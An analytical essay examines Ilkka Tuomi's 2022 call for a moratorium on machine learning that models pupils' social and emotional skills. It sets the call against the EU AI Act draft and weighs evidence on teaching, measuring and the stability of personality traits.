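# Ilkka Tuomi on AI and the measurement of pupils' social and emotional skills

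## Before 2022: new school aims and the first draft of the AI Act

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence, 21st century competences, and socio-emotional learning in education*, asked what could follow if schools used machine learning to model and measure pupils' social and emotional skills. He concluded that the practice could cause major social problems, and he proposed a moratorium: a temporary halt on using data about these skills in machine learning systems until the impact on society as a whole becomes clearer. The article's subtitle, "More than high-risk?", takes up a legal category from the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. (This account of the article rests on its published abstract and on later writings in which Tuomi restates the argument.)

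### Tuomi's earlier work

Tuomi is a theoretical physicist with a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Helsinki, where he specialised in knowledge management, the study of how organisations keep and use what their people know. According to the la Caixa Foundation's profile *Ilkka Tuomi*, he was a principal scientist at the Nokia Research Center for more than a decade and also worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Since 2005 he has led Meaning Processing Ltd, an independent research venture.

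In his report for the JRC, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education*, Tuomi (2018) expected AI to change schools quickly, and not always for the better. Software is easy to copy, so once someone has programmed a bad teaching idea, it spreads as easily as a good one. His example was IBM's Watson Classroom, which promised teachers insight into each student's learning style, although a large body of research suggests that learning styles are more or less an urban myth. He also noted that vendors can easily sell schools products that solve their present problems, but find it very hard to sell products that require schools to change. Left to the market, AI might therefore mechanise outdated teaching and make it harder to replace.

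A deeper objection was to how these systems learn. Most of the AI successes of the 2010s came from supervised learning, in which a program trains on many past examples that people have sorted into categories. Such a program can only project past patterns into the future. When used to grade students, it reproduces the judgments of earlier graders, including their cultural biases. Its predictions about a student are based on the records of other people it has classed as similar, so it cannot deal with a student who breaks the pattern.

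Tuomi saw this as a threat to agency, by which he means people's freedom to pursue and accomplish the things that they themselves value. In 2018 he stressed that people can choose their future acts and so become responsible for them. A school that acts on predictions leaves them less room to choose.

In 2018 he recommended keeping humans in the decision-making loop, funding independent research and running experiments with teachers, rather than calling for a halt. He also wanted more data for training educational AI, and suggested that people could use their rights under EU data protection law to obtain copies of their own records, anonymise them and submit them to shared platforms. He said that continuous AI-supported assessment might make high-stakes exams redundant, and might help with "transversal" competences (those that matter across all subjects), which schools found hard to assess.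 In his article four years later, however, he wanted to stop machine learning on data about some of those competences.

### How social and emotional skills became school aims

Most of what Tuomi had in mind falls under two labels that became prominent in education policy over roughly the two decades before 2022. "21st-century competences" usually means abilities such as collaboration, communication, critical thinking and creativity. "Socio-emotional learning" means teaching that aims to develop abilities such as managing emotions, persisting and working with others.

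The usual argument for teaching social and emotional skills is that, because of economic and technological change, nobody knows which specific skills today's pupils will need, so schools should also cultivate the qualities that help people adapt. AI strengthened this argument. In his 2018 report, Tuomi discussed a model in which a competence combines expertise in a field with general ways of behaving. If machines supply more of the expertise, behaviour makes up more of the human contribution. He thought the model too narrow, since competence also depends on culture and tools, but it resembles the distinction he drew in 2022 between "epistemic" components of competence, such as knowledge and experience, and "non-epistemic" ones, such as social skills and attitudes.

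International bodies turned the general idea into lists of skills. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs large international comparisons of schooling, launched a Study on Social and Emotional Skills, which surveys 10- and 15-year-olds in several cities. Kankaraš and Suarez-Alvarez (2019) organised the skills around the Big Five, the standard psychological model of personality, which has five broad dimensions, in *Assessment Framework of the OECD Study on Social and Emotional Skills*. Conscientiousness, for instance, became "task performance".

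The EU came to the subject through a recommendation on lifelong learning that the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, adopted in May 2018. The recommendation lists eight key competences, including "personal, social and learning to learn" (Caena, *Developing a European Framework for the Personal, Social & Learning to Learn*). The phrase is vague, and the JRC set out to specify what it covers. The resulting framework, *LifeComp* (Sala, Punie and colleagues, 2020), describes nine competences in three areas.

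| Framework | Area | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD study | Task performance | Getting things done as required and on time |
| OECD study | Emotional regulation | Staying calm and positive |
| OECD study | Engaging with others | Enjoying company and doing well in it |
| OECD study | Collaboration | Concern for other people's well-being |
| OECD study | Open-mindedness | Exploring things and ideas |
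| LifeComp | Personal | Self-regulation, flexibility, wellbeing |
| LifeComp | Social | Empathy, communication, collaboration |
| LifeComp | Learning to learn | Growth mindset, critical thinking, managing learning |

Some of these entries look like things schools have always taught. The Joint Research Centre's *LifeComp conceptual reference model* defines critical thinking as assessing information and arguments to reach reasoned conclusions, which is hard to separate from knowledge of the subject. Others come close to describing what sort of person a pupil is. "Growth mindset" is the belief that oneself and others can keep learning and progressing, and doubting it is not a mistake in the way that misplacing a decimal point is.

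Officials gave broad reasons for wanting these competences. The Joint Research Centre's *LifeComp* page lists personal fulfilment, relating to others, employability, social inclusion and civic participation. Sala and Cabrera Giraldez (2022) add that socio-emotional competences raise pupils' academic success and wellbeing.

LifeComp describes skills that schools could teach, but it does not commit anyone to measuring them. It offers material for curricula and learning activities, and no school has to use it. The OECD built its framework for measurement from the start. Kankaraš and Suarez-Alvarez describe choosing skills partly because those skills predict later outcomes and can be compared across cultures. Students rated themselves in questionnaires, and parents, teachers and principals supplied further information through questionnaires of their own. The aim was to tell policymakers and educators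 which conditions help or hinder these skills, rather than to give each child a lasting score.

In the first results, published in the OECD's *A new approach to look beyond academic learning*, students from advantaged backgrounds rated themselves higher than disadvantaged students did on every skill and in every participating city. Girls reported more responsibility, empathy and tolerance, while boys reported more stress resistance, emotional control and assertiveness. Because these are self-reports, some of the gap may come from how different groups describe themselves. Whatever the cause, a machine learning system trained on answers like these would pick up the group differences along with the skills.

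### From rule-based tutors to data-driven AI

From the early 1980s, most work on AI in schools went into intelligent tutoring systems, programs that try to do for one pupil what a private tutor does. Tuomi's 2018 report describes their typical design. A domain model represents the subject, and a student model represents what the pupil currently knows. An expert system, or pedagogical model, compares the two and selects the material the pupil sees next. An algebra program, for example, might hold the rules for solving an equation, detect that a pupil keeps dropping a minus sign when moving terms across the equals sign, record that as a gap, and set more exercises on that step.

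People wrote those rules by hand, so the approach worked mainly in narrow, unambiguous subjects such as mathematics and physics. In less clearly defined subjects, there was no obvious way to represent what a student understood. Ryan Baker, writing for the OECD in 2021, put the number of learners using these systems in the millions, though he also observed that much classroom computing still reproduced old practices such as drill.

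In data-driven AI, developers give a program many examples instead of writing the model by hand. The program finds statistical patterns that link observable data to the category the developers care about. Tuomi thought that with enough data such a system could probably produce student models good enough for practical use, even in domains where handwritten rules had failed.

This change matters a great deal for social and emotional skills. No expert can write down the rules of empathy as one can the rules of algebra, so older tutoring software could do little to address it. A machine learning developer doesn't need the rules, only many recordings of pupils with labels such as "engaged" or "bored". Whatever theory of engagement the labellers hold then becomes part of the system without anyone having to state or defend it.

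The method also encourages more observation of learners. Tuomi summed this up in 2018 as "no AI without UI" (user interface), meaning that a system that adapts to learners in real time needs a way to observe them. He expected commercial pressure to put sensors and cameras into classrooms and to use data from social media and games. Developers were already starting to use AI to diagnose attention, emotion and the dynamics of conversation in computer-supported learning, to form groups for collaborative work, and to predict which students would drop out. Other uses looked more benign. The Swedish company Lexplore screened children for dyslexia by tracking their eye movements as they read, and students at the University of California, Berkeley, could get course recommendations from a neural network. Tuomi considered such recommendation systems less ethically problematic because they use coarser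 data.

It is easy to overstate how far any of this had gone by 2022. In *State of the art and practice in AI in education*, published in the same journal issue as Tuomi's own article, Holmes and Tuomi (2022) reviewed and classified existing systems. They argued that high hopes for AI in education often rested on misunderstandings of what the technology could do, ignorance of the state of the art, and "exceedingly narrow views on the functions of education in society". The last complaint bears directly on the moratorium. People who think schools exist to transmit knowledge will judge a tutoring system by test scores, but the purpose of school can also be to help children become particular people, and test scores don't show how the system affects that process.

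### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act was to be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state once in force, with no need for national laws to carry it out (Library of Congress, 2021). The European Parliament and the member states had to agree on the text, and they were still working on it when Tuomi's article appeared.

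The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* lists three levels (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal), but most commentators count four because some of the less risky systems were subject to disclosure requirements.

- **Unacceptable risk:** The draft banned a short list of practices, among them manipulating people by subliminal techniques in ways likely to harm them, and certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities.
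- **High risk:** Companies could sell these systems if they met requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.
- **Limited risk:** People had to know that they were dealing with AI, as when they talk to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk:** The draft left these systems alone. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI* gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples, and notes that the vast majority of AI systems fall here.

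The high-risk list included two educational uses: deciding who gets into an educational institution or which one they attend, and assessing students, including in admission tests. The European Commission reasoned that such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. It added that badly designed systems could violate the right to education and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. These arguments concern access to education and work, and would apply equally to a system that marked only algebra. The recital on education does not mention how constant measurement might affect a child's development.

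The draft also let providers of high-risk educational systems check their own products against the requirements, with no outside inspection. The provider then declared that the product complied and registered it in a public EU database. Colonna, in *The AI Regulation and Higher Education*, notes that fines for breaking the rules could still reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. Colonna also found it unclear which systems the high-risk list covered. If a system predicts that a student will fail, and the student drops out because of the prediction, the university has not denied anyone access, so it is uncertain whether the system counts as one that determines access.

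The draft regulated emotion recognition more lightly. It defined this as using AI to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour that can identify an individual, such as facial images. It classed detecting emotional states as high-risk when police or border authorities did it. Elsewhere, whoever used the system generally had to inform the people exposed to it.

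For a school, that would have worked out roughly as follows. If cameras judged from pupils' faces whether they were bored, and the teacher used the result only to adjust the lesson, the emotion recognition rule required the school to tell the pupils. If the school used the same output to assess them, the high-risk requirements applied as well. Software that estimated a pupil's persistence from a log of clicks and answers would probably have escaped the emotion rule altogether, since persistence is not an emotion and a click log need not be biometric. It would have been high-risk if it counted as assessing students, and otherwise more or less unregulated by the draft. (Other law, including data protection law, continued to apply in every case.)

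The ban on social scoring came closest to Tuomi's concern. It covered public authorities that rated people's trustworthiness over time from their social behaviour or from "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics". But the ban applied only where the score led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, so it would not have covered an ordinary school report on a pupil's self-control.

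The draft let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list, but not to the list of bans. Some of the criteria for adding high-risk uses fit schoolchildren well, such as whether the people affected can realistically opt out and whether their age or a lack of power makes them vulnerable. The draft also had no category for a technology that should wait until people understand it better, although the Commission had once considered a similar delay. Colonna reports that while drafting its 2020 white paper on AI, the Commission considered a five-year moratorium on remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition) in public places, but chose heavy regulation instead.

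## The 2022 argument: why measuring these skills differs from testing knowledge

The halt that Tuomi proposed on 7 October 2022 covers any data about a person's "non-epistemic competence components", whatever device collects it, whereas the one the Commission considered in 2020 covered a single technique, biometric identification. The case for Tuomi's proposal depends on what these components are and why data about them would be more dangerous than data about a pupil's algebra.

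### What a competence consists of

The 2022 article contains a figure showing the components of competence, which Tuomi reproduced and explained eight months later in *Beyond Mastery* (2023). In this model, a competence is a capability to get things done, and it emerges when epistemic and non-epistemic components combine. Epistemic components are knowledge, domain-specific skills and experience, such as knowing how to program in Java or having repaired cars. Non-epistemic components include social and emotional skills, attitudes and behavioural dispositions. Repairing a gearbox, for example, takes both an understanding of gearboxes and the patience to keep going when a bolt is stuck.

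In the model, expertise exists in the context of tools and culture. *On the Futures of Technology in Education* (Tuomi, Cachia and Villar-Onrubia, 2023), a report for the JRC, takes an example from the 2022 article, that the maintenance engineer's skills exist because of the car, much as the programmer exists because of the computer. One can list the skills needed to make and maintain any device, which is partly why the EU's classification of skills and occupations now has more than 13,000 skill definitions. Where the context is culture rather than machinery, the result is a body of theory or norms, such as mathematics or law.

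In either case an examiner can check something outside the pupil, such as whether the gearbox works or the proof is valid. There is no comparable external check for patience, so psychologists mostly measure it by comparing people with one another.

### How psychologists build a personality scale

According to Tuomi, many non-epistemic components are rooted in personality, and psychologists typically measure them with scales found through factor analysis. In outline, researchers ask many people how well each of a large set of statements applies to them, such as "I finish what I start", "I tidy up after myself" and "I enjoy parties". They then calculate how closely the answers to each pair of statements go together. Suppose that people who finish what they start also tend to tidy up, while neither habit has much to do with enjoying parties. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small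 number of unseen variables, called factors, that would produce this pattern.

In the simplest case, with a single factor, a person's answer to a statement is

*answer = loading × factor + remainder*

where the loading is the strength of the link between the statement and the factor, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to that statement. If the researchers put everything on a standard scale, the correlation between two statements should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.56. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. The researchers look at which statements load heavily on the factor, give it a name such as "conscientiousness", and estimate each person's score from the weighted answers.

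The score compares people, so a pupil with "high conscientiousness" is more conscientious than other people. Factor analysis also needs people to differ, because if everyone gave the same answers there would be no correlations and so no factor to find. Psychologists use factor analysis on knowledge tests too, but the rules of algebra determine the right answers to an algebra test, however the pupils compare.

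### The argument step by step

The abstract of the 2022 article contains the beginning and end of the argument. *Beyond Mastery* supplies most of the middle, and one step is a reconstruction.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Social and emotional skills and 21st-century competences have become a major focus of education policy. | Tuomi, 2022 abstract; also in *Beyond Mastery* |
| Many of these components have their roots in personality, and psychologists typically measure them with factor-analytic scales. | Tuomi, *Beyond Mastery* |
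| Research suggests that it is possible to sort people by them at a very early age. | Tuomi, *Beyond Mastery*, citing the 2022 article |
| It is unclear how far anyone can teach them after children enter school. | Tuomi, *Beyond Mastery* |
| Institutions would use data on these components to sort people. | Reconstruction |
| Modelling and measuring these components with data-driven AI can lead to major social challenges. | Tuomi, 2022 abstract |
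| A moratorium should hold until the society-wide impact is better understood. | Tuomi, 2022 abstract |

The JRC report repeats the call for a moratorium but gives a different reason. Tuomi and colleagues write that more research is needed on how to frame learning objectives around these skills, and on how to support and assess them. They therefore call for a "temporary" moratorium until the social, educational and ethical implications are clear. This argument doesn't depend on personality being stable, so it would still hold if schools turned out to be able to teach conscientiousness. However, not knowing how to assess something is usually a reason to study it, and a further argument is needed to show that everyone else should stop in the meantime.

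### From measuring to sorting

Measuring a trait does not by itself harm anyone. The OECD's survey, for example, collects scores on these skills without giving each child a lasting mark. The argument that measurement leads to "major social challenges" therefore depends on somebody acting on the scores, most likely by using them to sort pupils.

Tuomi's own writing offers some support for this. In *Beyond Mastery*, he observes that qualifications awarded through tests play an important role in sorting people and stratifying society in many educational cultures. In a 2025 interview with the la Caixa Foundation, he defended part of this function, saying that society needs to trust that a pilot or a doctor has the necessary skills. Tuomi and colleagues add that some European countries already send pupils down different educational paths according to their expected achievement. If schools keep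 sorting pupils while their aims shift towards social and emotional skills, they will sort them partly by personality.

That would be worse than sorting by knowledge if the other steps of the argument are right. A twelve-year-old who fails algebra can study it, but a six-year-old with a low score for emotional regulation may have no equivalent remedy if it's unclear whether school can change the trait, and the score could stay with the child for years. A school that expected less of the child might also offer less, and later data would then seem to confirm the original score. *A Framework for Socio-Developmental Ethics in Educational AI* (Tuomi, 2023), published three months after the article, has social fairness as one of its three themes, so concern about unequal treatment would also fit its ethical framework.

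This argument could also be made against the curriculum itself. If schools can't teach a trait, they shouldn't make it an aim, with or without computers, and a teacher who writes "lacks persistence" on a report every summer is sorting children too. An objection to machine learning in particular must therefore show that it makes the problem worse, which it might do in at least two ways. First, it could make measurement nearly invisible. Tuomi and colleagues describe "stealth assessment", in which a digital platform gathers evidence about learners as a side effect of their ordinary activity. The platform can log that activity for a whole school career, whereas a questionnaire takes an hour and the pupil knows about it. Second, it could spread a bad idea of persistence to millions of children, since software spreads bad ideas easily, as Tuomi warned in 2018. This may be why the moratorium refers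 to the "society-wide" impact, which nobody could discover by inspecting one product at a time.

The premises also seem to conflict about accuracy. *Beyond Mastery* says in one passage that research suggests people can be sorted by these components very early. In another, Tuomi supposes that many of them are difficult to measure in educational settings. Both could be true, since a psychologist with a careful instrument and a large sample can measure things that can't be measured in a classroom. Better measurement would help if children are getting labels they don't deserve, but it would make things worse if the labels are accurate and children can't escape them. A moratorium guards against both harms, but whoever decides when to lift it needs to know which one is the problem.

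It is also unclear what counts as data on a non-epistemic component. An algebra tutor might record that a pupil spent four minutes on an exercise before asking for a hint, which is information about both the pupil's algebra and the pupil's persistence. Tuomi and colleagues acknowledge that, technically, collecting data on soft skills looks very similar to collecting data on knowledge. A moratorium on every record that might reveal persistence would shut down most educational software. A workable moratorium would have to apply to estimates of a pupil's persistence rather than to the raw logs.

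### Why these skills do not fit mastery learning

Another of Tuomi's reasons for treating these skills separately concerns teaching as much as measurement. Much educational software derives from mastery learning, a model developed by the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. The teacher sets clear objectives for a unit, teaches it and tests the class. Pupils who fall short get feedback on their errors, extra time and help so that they can reach the same standard as everyone else.

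Bloom (1978) reported that in a typical study, about 80% of a mastery class reached a level that only about the top 20% reached under ordinary teaching, and the class needed 10 to 15% more time. He concluded that almost all pupils can learn what schools teach if the conditions are right, and he thought this challenged the practice of grading, streaming and selecting them.

One teacher can't easily correct thirty pupils individually, and Tuomi sees much of the research on AI in education as an attempt to have machines do it. The attempt has partly succeeded in mathematics, as the handwritten tutors did. Mastery learning lets pupils take different amounts of time, but it uses the same indicators of achievement for everyone.

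Tuomi doubts that creativity or conscientiousness can work this way. It isn't obvious to him how anyone could maximise them, what maximising them would mean, or how far pupils could learn them by correcting errors. A pupil might check every sum four times and leave half the exam paper blank. More conscientiousness would not help her, and her teacher could hardly mark the checking as wrong. Creativity is harder still, because a pupil who gives the answer a program already holds has not produced anything new. Tuomi points out that even B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist who argued that reinforcement could teach any behaviour, called the teaching of truly creative behaviour "a contradiction in terms".

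This argument applies better to broad traits than to particular habits. A school can reasonably expect every seven-year-old to wait for a turn to speak, and it can teach this through practice and feedback, much as it teaches column addition. To do so, it needs only a minimum standard, not a maximum. Plenty of academic work also lacks a single standard, since two excellent history essays may have almost nothing in common. Tuomi himself notes that Bloom let teachers decide what pupils should master, and allowed creativity as an objective.

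Bloom's article also gives reason to doubt that early and stable differences are fixed. Bloom cited a correlation of about 0.85 between pupils' achievement in grade 3 and in grade 11, meaning that their ranking hardly changed in eight years. Figures like this supported the prevailing view that some children were good learners and others were not. Bloom answered that many of the differences were man-made and shrank once pupils got favourable conditions. The same could be true of conscientiousness, so differences that appear early and persist under existing schooling might not persist under another kind.

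Bloom even claimed that successful pupils became more alike in their motivation for further learning, and Tuomi lists motivation among the things that don't fit the model. Some of Bloom's evidence, though, concerned interest in the subject the pupils had just mastered, which may be easier to change than a general trait. None of this refutes Tuomi, who says only that the effect of schooling is unclear. But if these traits turned out to be teachable, the part of his case about a six-year-old stuck with a permanent label would weaken considerably.

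Tuomi returned to Bloom in an essay for UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025). Bloom's best-known claim, from 1984, is that individual tutoring raises results by two standard deviations. On a normal curve, that would put the average tutored pupil above about 98% of pupils in ordinary classes. Tuomi says the belief in AI personalisation rests on studies of this kind. He objects that standard deviations and randomised trials make little sense if the treatment varies from one student to the next.

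Tuomi's objection goes too far as a general rule. Researchers can assign pupils at random to tutoring or to ordinary lessons and compare their average algebra scores, even if each tutor behaved differently. The comparison works only because all the pupils sit the same algebra test. In *Beyond Mastery*, Tuomi suggests personalising the outcomes of education themselves, instead of guiding everyone towards the same outcomes by different routes. If each pupil is supposed to become creative in their own way, there is no common scale on which to calculate a standard deviation, so his objection seems right in that case.

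### Helping pupils with the same data

Near the end of *Beyond Mastery*, Tuomi nevertheless suggests a role for AI in relation to these skills. If many non-epistemic components really are difficult to learn and measure in school, he writes, the "bright future" of educational AI may lie in compensating for the behavioural and personality-related capabilities that a learner lacks. Such systems would particularly emphasise modelling the user's epistemic and non-epistemic components and how these develop. But a machine learning system can't model a pupil's persistence without data on it, and the moratorium would withhold that data.

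In consecutive paragraphs of the JRC report, Tuomi and colleagues restate the moratorium and then propose that researchers study a "technology-augmented learner", meaning the pupil together with the technology that supports the pupil. They do not comment on the conflict between the two ideas. Their concluding points on skills and assessment leave out the moratorium and suggest that AI could play a vital role as an assistive technology.

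Their examples of assistance are spell-checkers for dyslexic students and text-to-speech software for students with impaired vision. Neither needs a profile of the person. A spell-checker works on the text, and anybody can switch it on. Some support for non-epistemic capabilities could work the same way. A program could offer every pupil the option of breaking a long assignment into short stages with reminders, without estimating who is bad at planning. So compensation is compatible with the moratorium. The problem is the further idea that the system should model what the learner lacks. That idea has another difficulty, since Tuomi supposes from the start that these components are hard to measure, and a system that can't measure a weakness can't easily compensate for it.

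Software that follows rules written by people would also avoid the conflict, because the moratorium covers only machine learning systems. Tuomi says his approach would fit with existing work on open learner models, which let pupils see and reflect on the information a system holds about them. A pupil could enter that she finds it hard to get started in the evenings, and a few fixed rules could determine the program's response. But Tuomi doesn't limit his proposal to such programs.

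The two papers could be consistent, since the moratorium is meant to be temporary. *Beyond Mastery* describes a future direction for research, so researchers could wait now and build later. Tuomi doesn't make this argument, however, and it has a practical problem. The halt can't end until someone finds out what the impact is, and it's hard to study the effects of systems that nobody may run. Research on older forms of personality testing could answer part of the question. Answering the rest would probably require an exception for controlled trials, which the abstract does not mention.

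A more promising approach is to separate helping pupils from ranking them. Tuomi draws this distinction for assessment and homework in general. The JRC report contrasts formative assessment, which gives learners feedback, with summative assessment, which certifies learning and compares and sorts learners. In his interview with the la Caixa Foundation, he looked forward to homework that is more about helping students learn and less about "evaluating or ranking them". But he does not apply the distinction to the moratorium, which both the abstract and the JRC report describe as a halt on using these data in machine learning systems, whatever the purpose.

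If he did apply it, the moratorium would ban only ranking, and the modelling in *Beyond Mastery* could go ahead. That may not be safe, because a system that supports pupils who lack persistence must first identify them, and once the school has stored the result, a selective college or an employer may ask to see it. Somebody would have to prevent that, for instance by keeping the model on the pupil's own device and deleting it at the end of the course. A halt on all uses would be much easier to enforce, but pupils would go without any help that depends on the data.

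## Do the premises hold? Evidence on teaching and measuring these skills

### What school programmes achieve

Tuomi says it is unclear how far non-epistemic components can be taught after children start school. By 2022 researchers had tested hundreds of attempts to teach them, with mostly encouraging results. Chernyshenko, Kankaraš and Drasgow reviewed much of this work for the OECD in *Social and emotional skills for student success and well-being* (2018), and concluded that personality is malleable between the ages of 6 and 18. Tuomi cites their paper on whether the skills are "malleable".

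Their main evidence on schools is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Durlak, Weissberg and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of enhancing students’ social and emotional learning*, combined 213 studies of programmes for whole classes or schools, with 270,034 pupils aged 5 to 18. Just under half of the studies (47%) assigned participants at random. The authors expressed each result as an effect size:

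*effect size = (programme average − control average) / standard deviation*

The average effect on social and emotional skills was 0.57. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical programme pupil scored above about 72% of the control group. Only eight studies measured skills again at least six months later. The effect in those was 0.26, which puts the typical programme pupil above about 60% of the control group. Another meta-analysis, by Sklad and colleagues, found a much steeper decline. Chernyshenko and colleagues report that its 75 programmes had an effect of 0.70 on these skills immediately afterwards and 0.07 at follow-up.

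The skills Durlak and colleagues counted included identifying emotions from social cues, setting goals and resolving conflicts. Researchers assessed these through interviews, role-plays and questionnaires, but a child can learn to say what one should do when a classmate grabs the ball without becoming calmer. Everyday behaviour, such as getting along with others, improved by only 0.24.

The method of teaching also made a large difference. Programmes that taught specific skills in a planned sequence, with active practice and time set aside for it, had an average effect of 0.69 on skills, while Chernyshenko and colleagues give 0.01 for other programmes. Bloom's mastery learning would teach fractions in much the same way, so it may suit some of these skills better than Tuomi allows.

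Children supplied 53% of the outcome data themselves, but Durlak and colleagues found that self-reports did not produce larger effects than other sources. This makes it less likely that the children had simply learned which answers to give. Publication bias is a stronger objection, because published studies found larger effects on skills than unpublished ones. A statistical correction for missing studies cut the estimated effect on skills from 0.69 to 0.45.

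Later reviews are larger and report smaller effects. *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning* (2023) covers 424 studies from 2008 to 2020, with 575,361 pupils in 53 countries, and again finds improvements in skills, behaviour and achievement. According to *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools*, the 2023 review's average effect across all outcomes was 0.194 in the short term and 0.167 in the long term. The comparable figure in the 2011 study is 0.30, since its figure of 0.57 covers skills alone. KQED points out that proponents of these programmes carried out the 2023 review and much of the other research in the field.

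Effects look smallest where the outcome resembles a personality trait. *Universal, school-based, interventions to improve emotional outcomes in children and young people* pooled 71 studies with 63,041 people aged 8 to 18. The programmes reduced anxiety by about 0.09 standard deviations. Psychologists treat anxiety as part of emotional stability, one of the Big Five personality traits.

Schools can teach particular social and emotional skills, and the gains last at least for a while. Tuomi still seems to be right that the effect of schooling on broad traits such as conscientiousness is unclear.

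### Average gains and a pupil's rank

Trials like these compare averages, but sorting depends on rank. Suppose a programme raises the persistence of every pupil in a year group by 0.57 standard deviations. All of them are better off, but the pupil who was 950th out of 1,000 is still 950th, and a college that takes the top 200 would reject the same people as before. Psychological scales mostly score people relative to one another, so if the test publisher updated the norms, each pupil would get their old score back.

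A programme could change the ranking if it helped the lowest scorers most. The 2011 meta-analysis can't show whether this happens for the pupils of most concern, because it left out studies of children who already had behavioural, emotional or academic problems. *Teachers’ perceptions of the differential impacts* notes that research on whole-class programmes still focuses on main effects, meaning the average difference between groups. The programme results therefore do little to address the worry that a child could be stuck with a low score.

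Psychologists measure the stability of personality by testing the same people twice, some years apart, and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that nobody's relative position has changed, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. Chernyshenko and colleagues summarise a 2000 review by Roberts and DelVecchio, in which the seven-year correlation for personality levelled off at 0.74 only once people were at least 50. The correlation for IQ levelled off by the age of six to eight. Between 6 and 18, personality correlations were comparatively low.

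The review's estimates for the school years are close to 0.5. Using that round figure, and assuming that scores follow a bell curve at both ages, one can calculate how many pupils in the lowest tenth at the first test will still be there at the second. The table compares the result with Bloom's figure for school achievement.

| What is compared | Correlation | Of 100 people in the lowest tenth, number still there later |
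|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | 0 | 10 |
| Personality over seven school years (round figure) | 0.50 | 32 |
| Personality over seven years, after about age 50 | 0.74 | 50 |
| School achievement, grade 3 to grade 11 | 0.85 | 62 |

This weakens the contrast between the twelve-year-old who can study algebra and the six-year-old who can't study emotional regulation. Children's rank in school achievement appears to be more stable than their rank in personality. Some of this difference may come from measurement, since personality questionnaires are noisier than achievement tests and noise makes ranks look less stable. The changes in personality rank also don't show that schools caused them, because friends, families and puberty change children too. But the evidence doesn't support treating a low score at age eight as a sign of a fixed trait.

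Chernyshenko and colleagues give heritability estimates from 40% for agreeableness to 57% for openness. Heritability is the share of the differences between people, under existing conditions, that is associated with genetic differences, so it doesn't limit what a new kind of teaching could do.

Tuomi's related premise, that people can be sorted by these components at a very early age, holds up better. Chernyshenko and colleagues describe a study that followed 102 Swedish children and found the Big Five in parents' ratings at five ages, starting at about two. So a psychologist can rank small children on these traits, but many of the children's rankings will change by the time they leave school.

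Scores also depend on the age at which pupils are tested. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness tend to decline from late childhood into early adolescence before they recover. A school that tested all its pupils at 13 and kept the results would record many of them near their lowest levels of these traits.

Chernyshenko and colleagues also discuss the Perry Preschool Programme, which gave disadvantaged three- and four-year-olds with low IQs two years of teaching and home visits. The gain in IQ had vanished by the age of ten, but improvements in behaviour, such as less aggression, cheating and stealing, persisted. This is good evidence that early education can change children's behaviour for a long time, but weaker evidence against Tuomi, whose doubt concerns what happens after children enter school.

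### Measuring a trait by asking about it

OECD (2021) calls its survey the most comprehensive international effort to collect reports on these skills. There is a reasonable case that such reports measure something real. Chernyshenko and colleagues describe a Belgian inventory on which parents and teachers rated about 200 children in each of three age groups, the youngest aged five to seven. Ratings on the eight statements about perseverance were highly consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.91 or 0.92 in every group (1 is perfect). Researchers from eight countries built a second inventory from parents' own descriptions of their children, and it also reproduced the Big Five. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, argued in HuffPost's *Skills for Social Progress* that measurement makes these skills "tangible for educators and policy makers".

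High reliability of this kind means that pupils rated high on one statement tend to be rated high on the others. It doesn't prove that the statements measure perseverance, since a teacher who likes a pupil may give generous ratings on all eight. When pupils rate themselves, another problem is that their answers depend on whom they compare themselves with. A girl who does an hour of homework may call herself lazy if her classmates all do two hours, and hard-working if they do none.

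These errors matter less in a survey than in an individual pupil's record. The OECD sampled schools at random and then pupils within them, aiming for about 3,000 pupils per age group in each city. If the pupils' errors were independent, the error in the average would be about 1/55 of a single pupil's error, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size (√3,000 ≈ 55). A city can therefore learn something from answers that would be too unreliable to use in decisions about one child. But errors that everyone shares, such as those from a local habit of modesty, remain in the average.

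The OECD has since looked for alternatives to questionnaires. *Social and emotional skills* (Steponavičius, Gress-Wright and Linzarini, 2023) reviewed which skills are teachable and supported the development of direct assessments, which an OECD project intends to use alongside self-report. In a direct assessment, the assessor observes what a pupil does, such as how long the pupil works on a hard puzzle before giving up.

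### Inferring a trait from faces, logs and text

Machine learning could allow direct assessment on a large scale, and cameras were the most controversial way of attempting it. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they express anger in some other way, and they also scowl when they aren't angry. They concluded that one can't confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. A pupil frowning at a quadratic equation, for example, may be annoyed or just concentrating.

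Researchers in affective computing, the field that builds systems to detect emotion, have partly addressed the limits of reading faces by adding other signals. D'Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, examined 90 systems that combined signals such as face, voice and posture. In 85% of them, the combination was more accurate than the best single signal, by about 10% on average. The improvement was smaller for natural expressions, the kind mostly found in classrooms, than for acted ones. Correctly detecting that a pupil is bored at one moment also falls far short of measuring persistence.

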